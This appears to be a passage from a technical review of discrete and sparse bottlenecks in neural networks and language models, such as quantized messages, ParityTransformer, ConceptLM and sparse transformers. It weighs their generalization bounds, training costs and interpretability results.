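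The comparisons give the quantized networks two advantages. First, Liu and colleagues chose settings, including $G$ and $L$, using a separate set of changed data, such as grids with four objects. The ordinary networks had no $G$ or $L$ to adjust. This probably matters little, because the quantized networks did better over a wide range of both. Second, Liu and colleagues picked tasks that depend on communication and in which a few discrete facts, such as "something is blocking the way", are enough. The results therefore show that discrete messages can help, but not how often they would.

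It is also unclear why discrete messages help. No reported test used a separate codebook for each module, so the benefit could come from limiting the information in each message rather than from sharing a vocabulary. Nobody swapped one trained module for another either, although the hypothesis was partly that discrete messages would make this easier.

### What the theory covers

Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a network's average loss on $n$ training examples and its expected loss on new ones. It applies to the part of the loss that comes from any one of the $L^G$ possible messages. If the codebook is fixed and the loss is never larger than $\alpha$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ this gap is at most

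$$\alpha \sqrt{\frac{G \ln L + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The proof compares each message's frequency in the training examples with its true probability. The comparison has to hold for all $L^G$ messages at once, which is where $\ln L^G = G \ln L$ comes from.

For continuous messages of $m$ numbers, the proof divides the space into small balls and treats each ball like one message. The bound becomes

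$$\alpha \sqrt{\frac{m \ln(4\sqrt{nm}) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} + \frac{\bar\varsigma R}{\sqrt n}$$

where $R$ is the maximum length of a message and $\bar\varsigma$ measures how sharply the loss can change within a ball. The last term is the sensitivity to noise. It disappears with quantization because all vectors with the same codes produce exactly the same loss.

With 10,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$, 15 segments and 30 codes, the first bound is $0.05\alpha$. For a continuous message of 512 numbers, the second bound is $0.48\alpha$ even without the noise term. Reducing it to $0.05\alpha$ would take over a million examples.

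This advantage matters less for the total loss. The paper's bound on that loss, which also allows for a learned codebook, contains $L^G$ rather than its logarithm. With 15 segments and 30 codes, the bound would fall below the maximum loss only after about $4 \times 10^{22}$ examples. The bound for continuous messages is even worse, but neither is useful at this size.

The theorems also assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so they can't explain the results on changed data. Resistance to noise carries over to new data as long as the changes are small. In the earlier example, moving a segment from (0.9, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.3) leaves its nearest code at (1, 0). But moving it from (0.9, 0.49) to (0.9, 0.51) changes the nearest code to (1, 1), so quantization turns a tiny difference into a large one.

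### Letting the network choose the bottleneck

A message about an empty scene needs fewer bits than one about a crowded scene, but a fixed bottleneck allows the same number for both. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization*, give the network several quantizers to choose from. Quantizer $t$ has its own codebook, with $L_t$ codes for each of $G_t$ segments, and a learned key $k_t$. A small network $f$ turns the message into a query, which gives each quantizer a probability:

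$$\pi_t = \frac{\exp(k_t^\top f(h))}{\sum_j \exp(k_j^\top f(h))}$$

Gumbel-softmax then selects one quantizer. The training loss includes a penalty proportional to $G_t \ln L_t$, so a wider bottleneck has to improve the predictions enough to offset its larger penalty. For example, 16 codes and one segment give a penalty of 2.8, while 256 codes and four segments give 22.2. Adding an option to send the message unquantized, with a penalty as if the codebook had a billion codes, helped in some tasks.

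In a hierarchical version, the message passes through all the quantizers in turn, from the one with the most segments to the one with the fewest, and the network selects one of the intermediate results.

In the 2023 version of the paper, *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization for Heterogeneous Representational Coarseness*, Liu and colleagues added a test on newly collected images, which they cropped in ten ways that did not occur in training. The task was again to predict movement with a graph network. In the table, "fixed" is the original method and "adaptive" is the hierarchical version (higher scores are better).

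| Task | Usual images: continuous | Fixed | Adaptive | Changed images: continuous | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.130 | 0.152 | 0.177 | 0.090 | 0.102 | 0.117 |
| Bank Heist | 0.397 | 0.371 | 0.414 | 0.198 | 0.251 | 0.271 |
| Berzerk | 0.436 | 0.584 | 0.580 | 0.335 | 0.483 | 0.512 |
| Boxing | 0.873 | 0.908 | 0.957 | 0.678 | 0.701 | 0.761 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.057 | 0.099 | 0.110 | 0.051 |
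| Pong | 0.169 | 0.201 | 0.225 | 0.109 | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| Shapes on a grid | 0.674 | 0.672 | 0.692 | 0.410 | 0.559 | 0.601 |
| Space Invaders | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.232 | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.182 |
| Average | 0.371 | 0.403 | 0.417 | 0.253 | 0.304 | 0.330 |

The row for shapes is the best evidence for the original hypothesis. A fixed bottleneck makes no difference on the usual images but raises the score on changed ones from 0.41 to 0.56. In Berzerk, it adds 0.148 on both kinds of image, so it improves the model overall but not its ability to generalize. These two tasks account for over 70% of the fixed bottleneck's total gain on changed images.

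Letting the network choose adds less, about 0.03 on average for changed images. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. In Ms. Pac-Man, the adaptive network scores less than half as much as the fixed one. The two networks did about equally well when the changed images contained only a few kinds of cropping, but the adaptive one outperformed the fixed one as the variety increased, as Liu and colleagues had predicted.

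They also tested messages between separate agents that learn to cooperate. In one game, three agents had to cover three landmarks without colliding. In the other, GhostRun, a team had to avoid randomly moving ghosts. Each agent saw only part of the scene and broadcast an encoding of what it saw. Both adaptive versions beat a fixed bottleneck in the landmark game. In GhostRun, the hierarchical version beat the fixed bottleneck and the simpler one tied with it.

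The fixed bottleneck in these games had 16 codes and one segment, so a message could carry at most 4 bits. This was the smallest setting available to the adaptive agents, which could use up to 256 codes and four segments, or 32 bits per message. The adaptive agents may have won simply because they could send more information, and a comparison with a fixed 32-bit bottleneck would test this.

The networks tended to use tighter bottlenecks on tasks where they scored badly. Liu and colleagues suggest that harder tasks either make it difficult to find the best bottleneck or call for stronger restrictions. The tight bottlenecks could also have caused the bad scores. The Ms. Pac-Man result fits this explanation, since the network did much better on that game with continuous messages.

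The accompanying theorem averages the earlier bound over the quantizers, weighted by how many examples use each, and adds a cost for having $N$ of them to choose from:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2N \ln 2 + 2 \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

For bottlenecks as small as those in the multi-agent games, allowing a choice of bottleneck loosens the bound more than using a smaller one tightens it. With $\delta = 0.05$, a fixed bottleneck of 256 codes and four segments has a bound of $3.5\alpha/\sqrt n$. Choosing between this bottleneck and the smallest one for each message gives a bound of at least $4.8\alpha/\sqrt n$, even if every message uses the smallest. The proof also assumes that all $n$ examples used each quantizer, and correcting this would loosen the bound further. An adaptive bottleneck could still reach a lower training loss, but this has to be shown by experiment.

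### Discrete states in longer computations

More recent work applies the idea to networks that repeat the same step many times, where small errors can build up. If each step adds 0.02 to a value that should stay at 1, the value will be 1.6 after 30 steps, closer to 2 than to 1. Rounding to the nearest whole number after every step removes the error before it can grow.

*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a discrete bottleneck for this purpose in a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly. The task was to evaluate a network of arithmetic formulas modulo 23, such as $x_{23} = x_7 + x_{42}$, where each result feeds into later formulas. The model was trained on problems with up to 32 variables and tested on problems with up to 128. An answer counted as correct only if every variable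 was right.

Ordinary transformers that learned to write out their steps became much less accurate as the problems grew, while the new design solved problems several times larger than those in training with perfect accuracy. It combined the bottleneck with three other changes: more repetitions for larger problems, training on the correct intermediate results, and a mechanism for correcting errors. The result is therefore evidence for the combination rather than for the bottleneck alone.

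Networks that imitate known algorithms give similar results. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) restricted such networks to a finite set of predefined states. The networks got perfect test scores on several algorithms, and the researchers proved that the learned algorithms are correct for any input. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) describes a network that returns to discrete states after each step of a sorting algorithm and sorts sequences of 64 and 128 items without error.

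These results are much stronger than those for learned messages, but the networks also got much more help. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova chose the states in advance and trained the network on the correct transitions between them. The sorting network also closely follows the algorithm's structure, and its creators ask how much of an algorithm must be built in before a network can run it reliably. In Liu and colleagues' method, the network has to learn useful codes by itself.

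### How much of this applies to language models

None of these experiments used ordinary text. The graph networks tracked a few objects, and the transformer answered questions about simple shapes. The arithmetic task is closer to reasoning in language models, but each variable has one of 23 known values. Nobody has a comparable list of states for a paragraph of text, and many things a language model represents vary by degree.

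Quantization also improved the accuracy of Liu and colleagues' transformer on familiar data but reduced that of Tamkin and colleagues' Wikipedia models. The amount of training data may be one reason. A tight bottleneck can stop a network from fitting accidental details of a small dataset, but a language model trained on hundreds of millions of tokens benefits less from this and still loses information. The codebooks also differ in size and position, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

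A codebook transformer also only partly matches the hypothesis. Each of its heads has a separate codebook, so the model has 384 vocabularies instead of a shared one. Its residual stream carries continuous information past every codebook, and this information can still be unfamiliar in a new situation.

The released Wikipedia models would allow a first test of whether discrete messages help with new situations. Researchers could measure the perplexity of the codebook model, and of the same model fine-tuned without codebooks, on Wikipedia and on increasingly different text, such as fiction, legal documents and computer code. If discrete messages help, the gap between the two models should shrink as the text becomes less familiar. Testing the effect of a shared vocabulary would require training two more models with equally wide bottlenecks, one with a single codebook for all heads and one with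 a separate codebook for each head.

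## Sparse bottlenecks trained into a model from the start

Tamkin and colleagues added codebooks to language models already trained without them. A model trained with a bottleneck from the first step can organize its whole computation around it. But the bottleneck then slows down all of pretraining, so its computational overhead matters much more.

### Why large learned codebooks become too expensive

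A codebook takes memory to store and time to search, and both grow with the number of codes. Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, measured this by putting a plain top-k bottleneck at every layer of a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Each feature had one learned vector for scoring and another for output. With 32,768 features per layer, the model grew to 4.5 billion parameters. With 131,072, it grew to 14.2 billion and ran out of memory when every GPU held a full copy.

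Scoring 32,768 features takes about 67 million multiplications per token in each layer, twice as many as an ordinary MLP block in a model of the same width. The bottleneck made training take 3.15 times as long per token. In a smaller model with 131,072 features per layer, it took 16 times as long.

Arranging the features in a hierarchy and scoring only a promising part of it reduces the number of scores to compute, but it can still be slow on a GPU. The GPU has to load each feature's vector from its main memory, which is slow unless many tokens in the batch use the same vector. Rare features matter for interpretability, but only one token per batch may use a given rare feature.

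### Directions computed from an index

Mack and colleagues' ParityTransformer doesn't store the features' directions. It computes each one from the feature's number whenever it needs it:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathcal{R}\big(M\,\text{bits}(i)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the width of the residual stream, $\text{bits}(i)$ is the feature's number in binary, and $M$ is a fixed table of zeros and ones with one row per coordinate. Each row selects some of the bits, and the coordinate is $+1/\sqrt d$ if an even number of them are 1 and $-1/\sqrt d$ if an odd number are. The model is named after parity, which is whether a count is even or odd.

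With four coordinates, the rows are numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Feature 3 is 11 in binary, which has zero, one, one and two 1s in common with those row numbers. Odd counts give a minus sign, so its direction is (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. Feature 2 is 10 in binary, so its direction is (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, which is perpendicular to feature 3's.

Longer numbers give more directions than there are dimensions, so the directions cannot all be orthogonal. For $d = 2{,}048$, the table has 22 columns and takes up less than 6 kilobytes, but it defines about 4.2 million directions. Storing each coordinate of those directions as a 16-bit number would take 17 gigabytes per layer.

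Mack and colleagues prove that the inner product of any two directions is at most $2/\sqrt d + 1/d$ in absolute value. This is about 0.06 for the small model and 0.04 for the large one, where 1 would mean identical directions. At a width of 2,048, any two directions have opposite signs on between 979 and 1,069 coordinates. Multiplying the signs of two features coordinate by coordinate gives the sign pattern of a third feature, and the average of those signs is the inner product of the first two, so the bound follows if every pattern except that of feature 0 has nearly as many pluses as minuses. The table comes from an error-correcting code with this property, a construction that the language model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested.

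The guarantee covers only pairs of features. In the worst case, the small overlaps of dozens of active features could add up to more than the strength of one feature, though overlaps with mixed signs would mostly cancel.

These directions are fixed, unlike the codes in a codebook. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will lead to interpretable features if a sparse bottleneck uses it, because the rest of the model learns to give the directions a meaning.

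### Searching from the top down

The bottleneck sits in front of each MLP block, which receives only the combined vector of the selected features. In the small model with three levels, the search works as follows:

1. The first 1,024 features are simply the coordinates of the activation, so their scores need no calculation. The layer keeps the 16 that are largest in absolute value.
2. Each of these has 256 children on the next level. The layer scores up to 4,096 of the roughly 32,000 features there and keeps 32.
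3. Each of the 32 again has 256 children. The layer scores up to 8,192 of roughly 98,000 features and keeps 64.

The layer evaluates about a tenth of its 131,072 features and activates 112. Each child's number differs from its parent's in a fixed set of bits, so its direction is the parent's with the corresponding signs flipped. These sets are the same for every parent, so the layer can score all the children with one small shared matrix.

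The hierarchy is random, so a parent isn't necessarily a broader concept than its children. The search can also miss a feature that matches the activation well if none of its parents score highly.

### Signed strengths and dying features

The layer multiplies each selected direction by a positive or negative strength, adds the results, and rescales the sum to the length of the input. A codebook layer instead adds each code at a fixed length. Positive and negative strengths of the same feature usually represent unrelated things, so Mack and colleagues treat them as two features when they interpret the model.

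As in top-k SAEs, the exact strengths of the active features can carry information beyond which features are active. The two-level models activate 48 features. The choice of features conveys at most about 490 bits, and their strengths, at 16 bits each, could add another 768.

In early experiments, up to 90% of the features died during training. Because the directions are fixed and could not be moved to where the activations are, Mack and colleagues changed how the features compete. The layer standardizes each feature's score by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. Suppose feature A's scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and feature B's average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If A scores 5.5 and B scores 1.8, their standardized scores are 0.5 and 4, so B wins despite its lower raw score. In those experiments, this stopped features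 from dying without forcing them all to be equally common.

### What the training costs

Mack and colleagues trained each ParityTransformer on 20 billion tokens and compared it with an ordinary transformer that reached about the same loss:

| | Small (about 200M parameters) | Large (1.3B parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, two-level ParityTransformer | 3.158 | 2.808 |
| Loss, ordinary transformer | 3.135 | 2.828 |
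| Tokens for the ordinary transformer | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of training tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Time per token, two levels | 1.47 times | 1.22 times |
| Time per token, three levels | 2.06 times | 1.55 times |

The paper estimates that a ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion parameters requires 8 to 14 times the training resources of an ordinary model of similar ability. This range matches 6.7 multiplied by slowdowns of 1.2 and 2.1. But the 2.1 slowdown comes from the small model, and the slowdowns measured at 1.3 billion parameters would give a range of only 8 to 10. The paper also cites an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times for transformers in which most of the weights are zero.

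The ratio falls as the model grows, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The baselines also differ in that the large one completed a learning-rate schedule planned for 3 billion tokens, while the small one stopped partway through a longer schedule. Another large baseline that stopped partway needed 6.8 billion tokens to reach a similar loss. A small baseline that completed a shorter schedule might therefore have needed far fewer than 2.13 billion tokens, which would raise the small model's ratio above 9.4.

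### Editing, steering and explaining the features

For most interpretability tests, Mack and colleagues used a version of the large model trained with two extra losses. Its loss was slightly higher, at 2.842, and it predicted the last word of LAMBADA passages correctly 26% of the time, compared with 29% for the ordinary transformer. In these tests, they compared it with an ordinary transformer that had SAEs fitted to it after training.

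The circuit-editing test used pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that". It changed one, two or four features in one layer to move the first prompt's activation towards the second's, then measured whether the predicted pronoun flipped. The other tasks were completing a sentence with the right name and choosing an end year later than a war's start year. ParityTransformer features needed fewer edits than those of four kinds of SAE on all three tasks. The advantage was smallest on the name task, which depends mostly on attention.

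One rule favoured the ParityTransformer because a single edit could replace one of its active features with another and change the strength, whereas an edit to an SAE changed only the strength of one feature. Swapping two SAE features would take two edits. The task with years also had only 17 to 23 usable prompt pairs.

Mack and colleagues tested steering with 100 concepts, such as religion and war, and the openings of 30 news texts. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 0.5 means "very subtle hints" of the concept, the highest average concept score was about 0.23 for the ParityTransformer and 0.18 for the SAE, so both effects were weak on average. The ParityTransformer's texts lost less fluency as the steering grew stronger. The ParityTransformer was steered at several layers and the SAE model at one, because this worked best for each. Mack and colleagues suggest that each later bottleneck removes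 some of the unnatural activity that steering adds, because it passes on only a few features.

They also ran SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs. One of the two kinds compared was the Matryoshka SAE, in which smaller groups of features are trained to reconstruct the activation by themselves.

| | ParityTransformer | Top-k SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.769 |
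| Automated interpretability | 0.796 | 0.859 | 0.891 |

The ParityTransformer also showed almost no feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the model has a separate feature for snakes.

Features built into the model scored worse on automated interpretability than features fitted afterwards. This is the test that comes closest to measuring whether people can understand the features. However, Mack and colleagues point out that SAEs fitted to untrained transformers can score almost as high as those fitted to trained ones, so the test may reward features that have little to do with what a model computes. Built-in features have the advantage of being the MLP block's only input, whereas an SAE feature can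 be easy to describe even if the model never uses it.

### Codes as something to predict

*Next-concept prediction* uses codes to make a model better at predicting text. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a model called ConceptLM in *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models*. The model averages the activations of every four neighbouring tokens into one vector, called a concept. It quantizes this vector with grouped codebooks, using one segment per attention head and 64 codes per segment. With 12 heads, the codes for four tokens carry at most 72 bits.

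Two extra transformer layers read the earlier concepts and predict the next one. For each segment they give every code a weight and add up the weighted codes. ConceptLM adds the result to the activations of the tokens, and the rest of the model predicts the next token as usual. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lVert \hat c - c \rVert^2 + L_{\text{VQ}}$$

where $\hat c$ is the predicted concept, $c$ is the actual one before quantization, and the last term fits the codebooks. The model is therefore never asked to name the right code. If the codes are 0 and 1 and the next concept is 0.6, the nearest code is 1, but weights of 0.4 and 0.6 predict the concept exactly.

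According to Liu and colleagues, ConceptLM matches the largest ordinary model in their comparison with 76% of the training tokens, 63% of the parameters or 81% of the computation. These are some of the perplexities on held-out text like the training data:

| | GPT-2, 124M | GPT-2, 1.5B | Pythia, 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 22.04 | 14.99 | 8.88 |
| Ordinary model with two more layers | 21.22 | 14.94 | |
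| ContextLM (averaged vectors, no codebooks) | 20.68 | 14.60 | 8.67 |
| ConceptLM | 20.56 | 14.40 | 8.70 |

Most of the improvement is already present in ContextLM, so it comes from working with groups of tokens rather than from the codebooks. Consistent with this, an ablation that trained ConceptLM on the token loss alone left its perplexity on this kind of text unchanged at 12.64 and lowered average accuracy on nine tasks from 40.3% to 39.6%. Adding the method to an existing model with 8 billion parameters gave an average score of 47.6 on four tests, compared with 47.5 for training that model further without it. The paper doesn't report whether people can interpret the codes.

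### Sparsity without a codebook

The self-ablating transformers of Ferrao and colleagues impose sparsity only during training, when learned gates keep the $k$ highest-scoring neurons or attention units in each group. The backward pass uses a softmax of the gate scores, with a temperature equal to the gap between the $k$-th score and the next one. The "local" version selects units separately in each transformer block, while the "global" version selects them for all blocks in a first pass over the text and applies the selection in a second pass.

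With the gates removed, an automatic method found a circuit for completing a sentence with the right name that had 30 connections in the best cases, compared with 79 in a normally trained model. The average score for automatic explanations of neurons rose from 0.41 to 0.46 in the one version tested this way. Perplexity rose from 5.73 to between 6.47 and 6.97, a considerable increase for children's stories (13% to 22%). Tightening the limit didn't reliably shrink the circuit. The local version's circuit had 36 connections at $k = 8$, 30 at $k = 4$ and 54 at $k = 2$.

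A newer design keeps the restriction after training. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a five-layer model trained on TinyStories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active stay on for each token. A neuron resembles a key-value pair because its input weights determine when it is active and its output weights are the vector it adds.

A language model wrote descriptions of neurons, then used them to judge whether a neuron was active in a passage. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. Guessing would give 50%. For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to recover 95% of the probability that the full model gave to the right word, and the median was 12.

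The ordinary model reached the same loss with an eighth as many neurons. Across 35 models, the loss followed

$$L \approx 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream and $K$ is the number that stay on. Going from 64 active neurons to eight would thus take about 2.3 times as many neurons for the same loss. But this design has to compute every neuron to find the top eight, so it would run into the same scoring cost as a large learned codebook.

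Korznikov and colleagues also used the model to test methods for finding features after training, because its true features are known. They fitted an SAE to the output of one MLP block, with exactly the right number of features. On average, the closest SAE direction to each neuron's true output vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.47. A transcoder, which works from the block's input, reached 0.71. This is good evidence for building sparsity in, since an SAE may not find a model's structure even when that structure is perfectly sparse.

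### Interpretable parts at the output

Some larger models of 2026 add readable units only after the last layer. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. Before the model scores the vocabulary, a module splits the final activation $h$ into three parts:

$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon$$

The first part is a weighted sum of about 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, the second is a weighted sum of unlabelled concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. The labels come from an automatic system that annotated more than a trillion tokens. The model scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the module didn't grow with scale.

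PRISM, from *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), does much the same with a few learned vectors called prototypes. It selects them by cosine similarity, as in a codebook, but weights them by that similarity. PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models or fell behind by at most 2.5 percentage points.

In both Steerling-8B and PRISM, the leftover part restores whatever the readable units miss, so the full activation still reaches the output. Steerling-8B randomly drops the leftover during training, and PRISM penalizes its size, which encourages the models to rely on the readable units without forcing them to. Neither design describes what happens in earlier layers.

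Other designs change the layers themselves. *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi et al., 2026) replaces attention with channels built around learned vectors, some of which come to stand for concepts such as "woman". *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) splits the residual stream into one part that only attention changes and another that only MLP blocks change. Restricting how heads mix information raised the loss from 2.42 to between 2.48 and 2.62, a 6% to 22% increase in perplexity. These increases don't include the effect of splitting the stream, which raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67 in a separate test.

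### What each bottleneck restricts

| Design | What is discrete | What has to pass through it | What stays continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook transformer | Which codes are on | The output of each head or MLP block that has a codebook | Residual stream |
| ParityTransformer | Which features are on | Everything an MLP block reads | Strengths, attention, residual stream |
| ConceptLM | The codes nearest to each averaged vector, used to fit the codebooks | Nothing | Predicted concepts and all activations |
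| Self-ablating transformer | Which neurons and attention units are on, during training | One of two computations that the training loss scores | Everything after training |
| Sparse Transformer | Which neurons are on | The output of each MLP block | Strengths, attention, residual stream |
| Steerling-8B and PRISM | In PRISM, which prototypes are on | Nothing, because of the leftover part | Strengths and all activations |

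The designs that let a continuous signal bypass the discrete part require the least extra computation, and one of them, ConceptLM, reduces the total. The ParityTransformer, which has the strictest limit on what an MLP block can read, needs several times as much training. These studies differ too much in size, data and baselines to show how much of the extra computation comes from the restriction itself.

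A reader can also conclude less from the list of active features because the features vary in strength. A ParityTransformer could select the same 48 features for "he" and "she" and still pass on the difference through their strengths, which a codebook layer can't do.
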